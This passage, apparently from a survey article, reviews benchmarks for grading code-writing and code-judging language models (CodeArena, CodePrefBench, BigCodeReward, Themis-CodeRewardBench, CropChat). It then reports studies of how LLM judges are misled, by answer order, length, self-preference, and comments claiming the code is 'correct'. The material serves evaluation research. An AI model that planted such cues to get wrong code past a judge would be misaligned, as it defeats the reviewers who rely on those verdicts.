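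Another task was to write a program that uses dynamic programming to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit and returns a list of those items. Judging by the raters' comments, one program returned the items but tried every combination, while the other used dynamic programming but returned only the total value. As with the two functions for removing duplicates, each met half the request. The three experts rated the pair 1, 2 and 3, so two favoured the program that returned the items and one slightly favoured the program that used dynamic programming, the faster method.

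Some disagreements come from missing context. One expert preferred the faster program because the other would become impractical with many items, but someone who expects only a dozen items could reasonably choose differently. In a survey of 25 programmers, Mokhova and colleagues found that the right balance on all four qualities depends on the project and its requirements. The remedy for such disagreements is a more specific instruction, since the same person might answer differently on different days.

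Errors and tastes call for opposite treatment. If one program is better and each rater has an independent 80% chance of seeing it, a majority of three will be right 89.6% of the time, so extra raters improve the label. For a difference in taste, majority voting hides what the extra raters reveal. Suppose that 60% of programmers prefer sparse comments and 40% prefer full ones. Over many similar pairs, the labels depend on how the dataset combines the votes:

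| Labelling rule | Labels favouring sparse comments | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.61 |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 77% | 1.22 |

The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. With one vote per pair, the odds are 0.6/0.4 and the gap is 0.41. When three votes match, the odds are 0.6³/0.4³, so the gap is three times as large. A unanimity rule like the one for CodePrefBench's 145 pairs would discard 72% of these pairs and make a mild majority look like a strong preference.

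Stating the criterion, as Themis does, separates people who care about readability from those who care about memory use. It doesn't help when people want different amounts of the same thing, such as comments. To capture those differences, a dataset would need to keep every vote and record something about the voter or the purpose of the code. Fang and colleagues take a step in that direction with separate rubrics for beginners and experienced developers.

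A single label for the Fibonacci pair would mark the sparse version as chosen and omit one expert's strong preference for full comments. Averaging the three ratings would give 2.3, a slight preference for the sparse version, even though none of the experts had a slight preference.

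## Which benchmarks test whether models can predict coding preferences?

A benchmark can use coding preferences to grade either models that write code or models that judge it. To grade a model that writes code, an evaluator gives it coding requests and has a judge compare its answers with another model's. To grade a judge, the evaluator shows it two answers and checks whether it picks the one already labelled as better. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, groups both kinds of benchmark under "code preference", but only the second kind directly tests whether a model can predict preferences. The first kind still depends on that ability, because an unreliable judge produces unreliable scores.

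CodePrefBench, BigCodeReward and Themis-CodeRewardBench test models that judge code, including reward models. Three other benchmarks test models that write code: CodeArena, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference*; AutoCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues built from requests made on BigCodeArena; and CropChat, which Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*.

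| Benchmark | Grades | Contents | What decides the better answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeArena (2024) | Writers | 397 requests | GPT-4o | o1-mini wins 89.3% |
| AutoCodeArena (2025) | Writers | 600 requests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 in first place |
| CropChat (2026) | Writers | 242 tasks | Tests and an LLM judge | Kimi K3 passes 39.3% |
| CodePrefBench (2024) | Judges | 1,364 pairs | Tests, processor instructions, static analysers, developers | 82.2%, without the developers' pairs |
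| BigCodeReward (2025) | Judges | About 4,700 votes | BigCodeArena users | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 66.2% |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench (2026) | Judges | About 8,900 pairs | Mostly commits and contest results | Themis-RM-32B, 91.8% |

### Grading writers with an LLM judge

CodeArena began with about 2,000 programming questions from the web. Four annotators picked 822 of them and wrote new questions based on them. Four senior developers then voted on whether each new question was valid and solvable, and Yang and colleagues kept the 397 that at least three approved. The questions cover 40 categories and 44 programming languages, including some that test-based benchmarks rarely cover, such as PowerShell. One question asks how to move all but two columns of a dataset into its metadata. Unit tests would be a poor way to judge answers to many of these questions.

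GPT-4o compares each model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, so a judge that always chose the first answer would give every model a 50% win rate. Of about 40 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini won most often, followed by o1-preview at 83.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 78.1%.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score almost the same on MultiPL-E, which runs tests on code for HumanEval problems in several programming languages. They average 79.9% and 80.2%. The gap is much larger on CodeArena, where DeepSeek's model wins 57.4% of comparisons and Claude wins 77.8%.

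Two models derived from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B pass tests at nearly the same rate on MultiPL-E but have very different win rates on CodeArena. The standard instruction-following version scores 79.4% on MultiPL-E and has a 68.9% win rate on CodeArena. Qwen2.5-SynCoder, which Yang and colleagues trained on nearly 20 billion tokens of synthetic instructions and answers, scores 78.8% on MultiPL-E but has only a 49.2% win rate on CodeArena. They call this a strong performance, but it is almost 20 points below the standard version's win rate.

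Yang and colleagues think that open models lose because they often return only code, while Claude and the o1 models also explain it. That may be right, but the two benchmarks also use different questions, and GPT-4o's preferences may differ from users'. No person compared the answers, so CodeArena measures human preference only as far as GPT-4o's judgments reflect it. Having people judge a sample of the same answers would show how closely the two agree. At least one published result is also wrong, since the win and tie rates listed for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 60.6% and 51.5%, add up to more than 100%.

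CodeArena can be confused with Code Arena, which is LMArena's voting site, and with another CodeArena. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes the latter, which gives more credit for problems that few models solve.

For AutoCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues chose 600 requests that match the mix of topics on BigCodeArena, so web design and games are common. An automated system runs each model's code and records the output or a screenshot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compares the result with GPT-4.1's, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these judgments into scores, with GPT-4.1 fixed at a 50% win rate. GPT-5 led by a sizeable margin, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second place. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking in case it favoured its own answers, but they kept other Anthropic models, whose answers may resemble the judge's.

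Human votes also seem to rank code-writing models differently than tests do. Zhuo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between BigCodeArena's ranking and that of BigCodeBench, which runs tests on Python code. BigCodeArena's correlation with votes on coding questions at Chatbot Arena, a general voting site, was 0.68. BigCodeArena ranked only ten models, and with so few, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.43 about a fifth of the time.

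### Tasks from real coding sessions

CodeArena and AutoCodeArena use separate requests, so they can't measure how well a model's code fits an existing project. Lu, Zeng and colleagues built CropChat from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, along with the commits made during them. Language models grouped the conversations and commits that served the same goal, then wrote one instruction for each group with every requirement that still applied at the end. CropChat has 242 tasks from 61 public projects and covers 14 programming languages. The researchers also built CropEnterprise, a private set of 56 tasks from a company's project. Across both sets, 87.6% of tasks depend on something the developer said after the opening message.

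An agent's patch must pass hidden tests and a quality check. For the quality check, an LLM judge rates the patch from 0 to 2 on each of clarity, design and fit with the project. A 0 means a defect serious enough to block merging, and a 1 means acceptable work. The judge does this three times. The patch passes the quality check if its median total is at least 3 out of 6 and no quality receives more than one 0.

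Kimi K3 had the highest pass rate, 39.3% of attempts, when it ran in Codex, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. It passed on 30.9% of attempts in a similar program called Pi. GPT-5.6-terra passed on 25% to 26% of attempts, depending on the program. On 26% of the tasks, every attempt by every model failed.

The quality check had little effect on these scores. It rejected 2.1% of the patches that passed CropChat's tests and 12.6% of those that passed CropEnterprise's. METR estimated that human maintainers would reject about half of test-passing patches. Newer models may write better code, but the check is also lenient, because a patch needs only an "acceptable" rating for each quality. Four of the company's engineers approved at least 97% of the criteria they reviewed for CropEnterprise. They didn't review the judge's ratings of agents' patches, so their approval doesn't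 show that the judge applies the criteria as a maintainer would.

CropChat's tests are also imperfect. Lu, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra assess patches for 30 tasks whose tests had already needed revision. By its assessment, the revised tests rejected 34% of GPT-5.6-terra's correct patches and accepted 24% of its incorrect ones. These 30 tasks were probably harder to test than the rest, so the error rates may be lower across the whole benchmark.

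### Pairs labelled by tests, measurements and developers

CodePrefBench doesn't need an LLM judge to supply the right answer. Liu and colleagues used a different source of labels for each quality:

- The 660 correctness pairs each match a human-written reference solution with a model's program that failed a test.
- The 352 efficiency pairs contain two correct programs, and the one that needs fewer processor instructions is better.
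- The 207 security pairs match a program that triggered a static analyser's warning with GPT-4o's repair, which no longer triggers it.
- The 145 human-preference pairs carry the labels from the developer study.

A judge receives the instruction, both programs and the criterion, such as which program is more secure. Liu and colleagues remove code comments from all pairs except the human-preference ones. A judge gets half a point for rating two programs equal, as in the developer study.

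| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, by majority | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2% | 79.5% | 71.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.5% | 71.9% | 90.3% | 58.6% |
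| Llama 3 8B after CodeFavor training | 58.2% | 75.0% | 98.6% | 69.0% |

Developers did much better than the models on correctness, perhaps because they could run the code. The models did better on efficiency. Training on CodeFavor's pairs raised Llama 3 8B to roughly the level of Llama 3 70B, which helped create those pairs. All the model judges date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

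The scores in the human-preference column are too imprecise to rank the best judges reliably. With 145 pairs, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the scores of Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by only ten pairs.

### Why near-perfect security scores can mislead

Mistral Large 2 chose the program labelled secure in 206 of 207 pairs. This result is excellent only if the analysers' warnings behind those labels were correct. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, a third of CodeQL's warnings and nearly half of Semgrep's were false alarms.

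Suppose that a fifth of the warnings behind CodePrefBench were false. In those pairs the original program never had the flaw, so there would often be no real difference in security. A judge that assessed security perfectly could only guess, and would match the label about half the time. Its overall score would be

```
0.8 · 100% + 0.2 · 50% = 90%
```

A judge that scored 99.5% would then be matching the analyser's mistakes, unless nearly all of these particular warnings were right. The score alone isn't enough to tell which is true, because a judge that detects the same suspicious patterns as the analyser would score equally well in both cases.

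The secure program in each pair is also GPT-4o's revision of the other, so a judge could succeed by recognising which version looks repaired. The correctness pairs have a similar weakness, because a person wrote every correct program and a model wrote every wrong one. A preference for human or model style could therefore raise or lower a judge's score, regardless of how well it detects bugs.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much lower on security mostly because it often rated the two programs equal. Under the scoring rule, it did so for about 55% of the pairs and chose the wrong program in only about 1%. When it chose one, it was right about 97% of the time. The developers' security score was low for the same reason.

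### Predicting users' votes

BigCodeReward tests judge models against the 4,731 votes that people cast on BigCodeArena. The judge reads all the user's requests in a conversation, along with each model's final program, and answers A, B or Tie. Votes of "both bad" count as ties, and a judge that always picks A or B gets every tie wrong. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two.

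Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 models twice, first with only the code and then with the results of running it, such as error messages and screenshots:

| Judge | Code only | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

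Having the results as well as the code helped 13 of the 15 models. In one example, a user wanted a simulator for the blur of frosted glass. Program A shows nothing until the user uploads a picture, while program B displays a scene immediately. The user preferred B. GPT-4o-mini chose A when given only the code, but chose B when also given the results.

The same example shows a limit of the method. The person who voted could upload a picture to test whether A's blur works, but the judges see only a screenshot of each program's opening state.

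Both models that did worse with execution results belong to the InternVL3 family. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem solving, where the output is usually text. The model may have had trouble with the screenshots rather than with execution results in general.

Judges probably did badly on ties. Zhuo and colleagues also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for A, B and Tie with equal weight. With execution results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 64.1% but a macro F1 of 48.9%. A gap this large suggests that it did much worse on one of the three answers, most likely Tie.

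The judges and the voters may also have used different criteria. The prompt told judges to consider several qualities but to give the most weight to whether every requested feature was implemented completely and accurately. Voters gave an overall preference and could put appearance first. Some of the disagreement may come from the prompt rather than the judges' ability to predict what people like. Newer models weren't consistently better at the task, since Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with voters less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

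AutoCodeArena's judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 62.2% of the votes on BigCodeReward when it had execution results. Averaging over 600 requests reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes on a model's score, but not the effect of any consistent difference between the judge's preferences and the voters'.

### Five criteria and eight languages

Paul and colleagues designed Themis-CodeRewardBench because earlier benchmarks for code reward models relied on correct and faulty solutions to simple, dated Python problems. Its pairs come from 13 datasets and cover the five Themis criteria and eight programming languages. The benchmark measures preference accuracy, and none of its labels come from user votes.

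AceCodeRM, the reward model that Zeng and colleagues trained on test results, shows why the broader coverage matters. Its 32-billion-parameter version is fairly accurate on correctness but close to guessing, or worse, on everything else:

| Criterion | Pairs (approximate) | Share from mined commits | AceCodeRM-32B | Best earlier model | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,780 | 17% | 73.7% | 88.8% | 94.3% |
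| Speed | 1,310 | 18% | 57.9% | 67.1% | 85.0% |
| Memory use | 290 | 87% | 40.5% | 77.2% | 95.2% |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,500 | 91% | 46.4% | 75.5% | 87.6% |
| Security | 990 | 78% | 49.6% | 78.3% | 94.6% |

AceCodeRM's 40.5% on memory use is too far below 50% to be chance, so its scores must favor some feature of the less efficient programs. Some other models score even lower because they write their ratings as text. LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, scores only 6.9% on memory use, probably because it gives many pairs equal ratings. Ties seem to count as failures here, although CodePrefBench would give half a point for each.

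Themis-RM-32B averages 91.8%. The average counts every pair equally, and more than half of the pairs concern correctness, so it favours models that specialise in correctness. Weighting each criterion equally lowers AceCodeRM-32B's average from 63.0% to 53.6%, but lowers Themis-RM-32B's only to 91.3%. Even the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 79.3%, higher than all but one of the nine earlier models with at least 70 billion.

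### How much of Themis's lead comes from familiar data?

About 39% of the test pairs come from the same commit-mining pipeline as Themis's training data. To prevent overlap, Paul and colleagues used training commits from before March 2019 and test commits from June 2019 to January 2021, and drew the two sets from different projects. Themis therefore can't have learned the test commits from its preference data.

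But the two sets still share a definition of improvement, because language models' ratings helped to select the commits in both. If those models tend to give higher ratings to changes with longer comments, for instance, Themis could learn that tendency in training and score higher on the test as a result, even though the two sets come from separate dates and projects.

Themis is also trained on data from RunBugRun and ECCO, two collections of contest programs, and the benchmark uses the test portions of both. Together with the mined commits, these collections supply about 71% of the test pairs. Themis has an advantage on these pairs over reward models trained on other kinds of data, even if none of the individual programs were in its training data.

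The mining pipeline can't easily explain the whole lead. Themis-RM-32B beats the best earlier model by about 18 points on both speed and memory use, although mined commits supply 18% of the speed pairs and 87% of the memory pairs. Contest data may account for some of the lead on speed. Paul and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on readability pairs, and it scored 71.1% on that criterion. This was below the best earlier model and far below the 86.1% of the same-sized model trained on all the criteria. Familiarity with the pipeline's readability commits was therefore not enough to beat the earlier model, although the readability-only model also had much less training data.

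Pairs from outside the pipeline would give a fairer comparison, but the benchmark has few of them for some criteria, with only 37 for memory and 128 for readability. The 128 readability pairs were checked with CodeQL, so they may reward agreement with an analyser, as CodePrefBench's security pairs do. The benchmark also includes 173 of those security pairs.

### Does it help to name the criterion?

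Paul and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Themis model to measure how much including the criterion in the input helps. The model averaged 89.8% accuracy when the input named the relevant criterion and 88.2% when it listed all five. A version trained and tested without any criterion averaged 87.9%. Compared with that version, naming the criterion raised accuracy by 4 points on readability but by only about 1 point on correctness and memory use.

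The gain may be small because few test pairs put two criteria in conflict. Each pair has one criterion, and a commit that makes code more readable may not make it worse otherwise. A reward model can then do well by picking whichever program is better overall. A harder test would include pairs whose label reverses when the criterion changes, as the label could for the duplicate-removing functions.

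Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on CodePrefBench, but they removed the criterion from the input of judges that had been trained with one. Average accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security fell from 75.7% to 70.6% for one judge and from 73.5% to 63.2% for another, with the largest drops on security. Using a general criterion that didn't name the quality being judged lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. Some of the loss may therefore have occurred because the judges weren't trained on inputs without a criterion.

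Other changes to Themis's training had larger effects. Removing the two extra terms from the loss lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 87.2%, and also skipping the first training stage, on general preferences, lowered it to 85.1%. Merging five models, each trained on a separate criterion, gave only 77.1%. Paul and colleagues suggest that the five models had learned to score on different scales.

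Training on more programming languages also improved accuracy. With 50,000 training pairs, a model trained on all the languages averaged 85.3% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for one trained on Python alone. The Python-only model's accuracy ranged from 70% on C# to 86% on Python, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small.

### Ranking longer lists and resisting tricks

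Developers often use a reward model to choose from many programs, which is harder than choosing from two. Paul and colleagues therefore had reward models rank 40 programs for each of a set of contest problems, in C++, Java and Python. They report Hits@10, which is normally the share of problems for which a fully correct program appears among the ten with the highest scores. They also used a separate set of pairs in which someone had altered the programs to fool a judge. The ranges cover the three languages:

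| Reward model | Hits@10 | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 97–99% | 81–83% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 95–96% | 72–75% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 95–96% | 72–75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 90–91% | 57–58% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 25–29% | 52–54% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 19–22% | 62–65% |

Athene-RM-70B had the highest average of the earlier models on Themis-CodeRewardBench, at 81.2%, but it did very badly at ranking 40 programs. If at least one of the 40 is correct, ten random picks will include a correct program at least 25% of the time. Good accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model can find a correct program in a long list.

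AceCodeRM-32B did worse than random picks would. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' finding that using their reward model to choose from 16 programs raised the average score of Llama's code. The two tests used different problems and programs, which could explain the conflict, but the first test could also have presented code to AceCodeRM in a mismatched format.

These tests don't use Themis's mining pipeline, so they also help show how much of its lead carries over to other data. CodeScaler-8B, which learned from test results, trails Themis-RM-8B by 4 points on the benchmark's correctness pairs but matches it on these tests. The larger Themis-RM-32B outperforms both 8B models, though Paul and colleagues had no CodeScaler model of that size to compare it with. Both tests measure only correctness, so they provide no independent check of Themis's much larger leads on memory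 use, readability and security.

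## What misleads a language model that judges code?

When an LLM judge disagrees with a human label, either one may be wrong. Researchers can isolate a judge's errors by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two programs, and checking whether the verdict changes. They can also give the judge code with known faults.

### Order of presentation

Mokhova and colleagues used the pairs their experts had rated to test whether 13 models have stable preferences. A model first chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting". In a new session, it chose between two programs that fitted those descriptions. The prompt allowed only the answers A and B. The researchers then swapped the options and asked again. They report two scores:

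- The consistency score is the share of pairs for which the model's choice of program matches its choice of description.
- The swap adjustment score is the share of pairs for which the model sticks with the same option after the swap, which means changing its letter.

Qwen3-8B scored 90% for consistency and 0% for swap adjustment, about what a model would score if it always answered "A". Suppose option A is the description "minimal commenting" in the first question and the sparsely commented program in the second. A model that answers A both times looks consistent. After the swap, A is the heavily commented program, so answering A again contradicts its earlier answers. Qwen3-8B kept the same letter after every swap, so its 90% reflects the position of the options rather than a preference about code.

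| Model | Consistency | Swap adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on both measures. GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls GPT-5, stuck with the same option when the two were swapped more often than the other models did, but only 63% of the time. It scored 25% for consistency, well below chance, so it usually chose the program that contradicted its stated preference. The loaded labels for complexity may partly explain this, since a model might reject the label for a slow program but still choose the program because it is short.

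This test probably shows order bias at its worst, because both programs work and the model can't reason before answering. But the bias also appears when judges predict developers' real choices. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on each pair in both orders. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer in 68.1% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same in both orders, but in only 55.6% of all pairs. These figures imply that about 82% of its verdicts stayed the same. On chat answers, only about 30% did for Atla Selene 1 Mini, a model trained specifically to judge.

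The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change. This doubles the number of judgments, and the remaining pairs are probably the easier ones. It also doesn't help when a judge's verdict always changes with the order, so Qwen3-8B would have no verdicts left. Reward models' scores don't depend on order, but the two that Mittal and colleagues tested were no better at predicting developers' choices. One performed close to chance in all three settings.

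### How models' ratings differ from experts'

Mokhova and colleagues then had five models rate all the pairs on the experts' 0-to-5 scale. They say they picked models with high combined scores in the first test, but they left out Gemini 3 Flash, whose combined score was higher than GPT-5 mini's or Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Most of the five models chose the ends of the scale much more often than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's ratings were distributed almost like the experts', except on commenting. But its ratings of individual pairs differed from the experts' mean by an average of 1.85 points, compared with 1.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.25 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A model can therefore produce a realistic mix of ratings while giving many of them to the wrong pairs.

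The experts' figure, 1.74, isn't comparable with the models' figures. It measures the distance between two experts' ratings, while a model's figure measures the distance between its rating and the average of three experts' ratings. For the Fibonacci pair, which the experts rated 1, 1 and 5, a model that answered 2 would be only 0.33 from the average. Cautious answers do well on this measure, so Qwen3-Coder's 1.25 doesn't show that it agrees with the experts more closely than they agree with one another.

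In a case study, Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs about complexity on which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed. They found that the model sometimes assumed facts the task didn't state, such as small inputs, and sometimes based its choice on qualities other than complexity, such as comments. They also criticised its reasoning, for example in a pair where it strongly preferred bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, to merge sort, which normally needs far fewer steps on a long list.

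That example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the three experts also favoured the bubble sort. GPT-5 mini also correctly identified that this merge sort kept removing the first item of a list, which is slow in Python because all the remaining items have to move.

### Comments and other surface features

Liu and colleagues trained their CodeFavor judges on code without comments. When they left the comments in the test programs, accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for a judge based on Mistral Nemo, and from 59.5% to 53.3% for one based on Mistral 7B. Accuracy in judging efficiency and security changed by less than two points.

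Liu and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured model-written comments, which in the correctness pairs appear only in the wrong programs. But the judges' training data contained no comments, so unfamiliar input could also explain the drop. Among new judges trained with comments, accuracy on correctness fell to 52.1% for one and rose slightly, to 60.5%, for the other. Both did worse on average over the three qualities.

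A cleaner test changes only the surface of a program. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took a correct and a wrong solution to each of 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed the original comments, made six kinds of change that don't affect what the code does, and asked judges whether each program was correct. GPT-4o's results for Python were:

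| Change | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

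The changes mostly made GPT-4o more or less willing to accept any program. They had less effect on its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, since the gap between the two columns stayed between 43 and 51 points. A feature that both responses in a preference pair share may therefore do little harm, but one that only a single response has could decide the label. By these figures, GPT-4o accepts a wrong program marked "correct code" almost as often as a correct program with misleading comments.

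Other judges were more easily misled. The "correct code" comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 16.5% to 41.9%. *Bias in the Loop* found similar effects from notes in the judge's prompt, such as a statement that one response was a "refined" version of the other. These notes raised accuracy when they favoured the better response and lowered it when they favoured the worse one.

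Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before deciding. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this reduced the average effect of the changes on verdicts from 8.4 to 4.1 points for wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct ones. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Stripping comments is simpler and works well for judging whether code runs correctly, but it doesn't remove odd names or unused functions. It also can't help a dataset that covers readability or explanation, because comments are part of what users want. A comment that describes the wrong task is a fault in code that someone has to maintain, even if the program works.

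### Length

Moon and colleagues also added up to eight unused functions to Python programs. Eight functions made the programs more than five times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 53.4% of wrong programs, up from 36.5%, and 89.3% of correct ones, up from 79.7%. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity, but neither should affect a verdict on correctness.

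Judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on general answers, some of which contained padding. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive scores favour longer answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers at −0.12. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off, a case where preferring length is correct.

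In the best evidence on length for code, Mittal and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer explanations in chats about programming, while developers preferred shorter ones. They used a language model to score how each pair of responses differed on a list of qualities, then estimated how much weight developers and judges gave each quality. Both groups saw the same answers, so this is a difference in taste and not just a reaction to artificial padding.

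### Favour for the judge's own code

A strong model often has good reason to prefer its own program. To separate good reasons from bad ones, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems that come with tests, including MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Eleven judges compared their own programs with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders and without the names of the models that wrote them.

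When exactly one of the two programs was correct and the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own, they were right more than 80% of the time. Models that wrote better code also judged code better, with a correlation of 0.90. But when a large judge's own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

That second result may come from a repeated misreading rather than favouritism. A model that misreads "at most n" as "less than n" may do so both when writing a program and when judging one, so it might equally prefer another model's program with the same mistake. Researchers could test this by showing the judge such a program.

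A judge's favouritism towards its own code can also be confused with general leniency. To separate the two, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares how many of each model's programs a judge accepts with how many pass the tests. A lenient judge accepts too many programs from every model, so only a larger excess for its own code suggests favouritism. This measure can still hide mistakes, because a judge that accepts five wrong programs and rejects five correct ones has no excess.

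Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict. Using a judge from another model family should also help, unless both models misunderstand the instruction in the same way.

### Wrong code that looks right

The hardest errors to catch are in code that has already passed some tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) collected 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers labelled 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stronger set of tests.

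Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but could not use the internet.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
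| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even at the best setting the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The reviewers rarely rejected correct patches. Opus rejected only 2 of 35 at each setting. If one in six submitted patches were wrong, 91% of the patches Opus accepted at high effort would be correct, compared with 83% of all those submitted.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. The prompt limited rejection to patches with an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so the reviewers may have judged that these defects didn't matter.

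They may also have been right. A language model checked the labels and concluded that, of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original problem report required the tested behaviour for only 6, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically significant for any model, though the sample was much smaller. The 45% therefore probably overestimates how often Opus misses real faults.

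Familiarity with the project didn't help. Given only the problem report, Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines in Django's official fixes, not counting lines already in the report, presumably because it had seen the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it could fully reproduce, compared with 31% for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may compare a patch with the fix it memorized and accept anything similar. Alternatively, the problems with memorized fixes might be harder to review.

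This study also shows the limits of giving a judge execution results. Such results helped most judges on BigCodeReward, where a screenshot can reveal a blank page, but running a program exposes a fault only if the input triggers it.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Naming the criterion in the prompt helps most when the judge might otherwise overlook it. When Liu and colleagues left it out, their judges' accuracy fell most on security, but the Mistral Nemo judge's accuracy on correctness rose slightly, from 63.0% to 64.8%. That judge apparently checked for correctness by default.

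A single criterion isn't enough to predict an overall preference. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) had a judge model write several criteria for each request and compare the two responses on each. For the duplicate-removing functions, the criteria might be whether the function changes the user's own list and whether a beginner can follow it. The model would favour B on the first and A on the second, and a final step would weigh the results.

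The system adds three further steps. It splits a criterion into narrower ones if the responses tie. It repeats each comparison with the responses swapped and drops any criterion whose verdict changes, so one unstable verdict doesn't cost the whole pair. It also gives the judge written guidance on where its earlier choices differed from people's votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this guidance from a fifth of the BigCodeReward data, and Li and colleagues tested the system on the rest:

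| Version of the judge (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 60.4% |
| Scores each response separately on each criterion | 55.0% |
| Compares the responses on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Also splits tied criteria | 62.2% |
| Also has general guidance on voters' preferences | 63.6% |
| Also drops criteria whose verdict changes after a swap | 64.6% |
| Also has guidance for each type of task | 66.3% |

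Criteria alone helped little, and scoring the responses separately made the judge worse. Most of the gain came from the guidance. Agreement rose to 64.4% when Li and colleagues gave the guidance to the original judge, which reaches one overall verdict. The rest of the system added only about two points.

The judge learns from the guidance what BigCodeArena's voters like. This helps it predict their votes, but may not help it find faults they seldom notice, such as security flaws.

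### How a biased label becomes a habit

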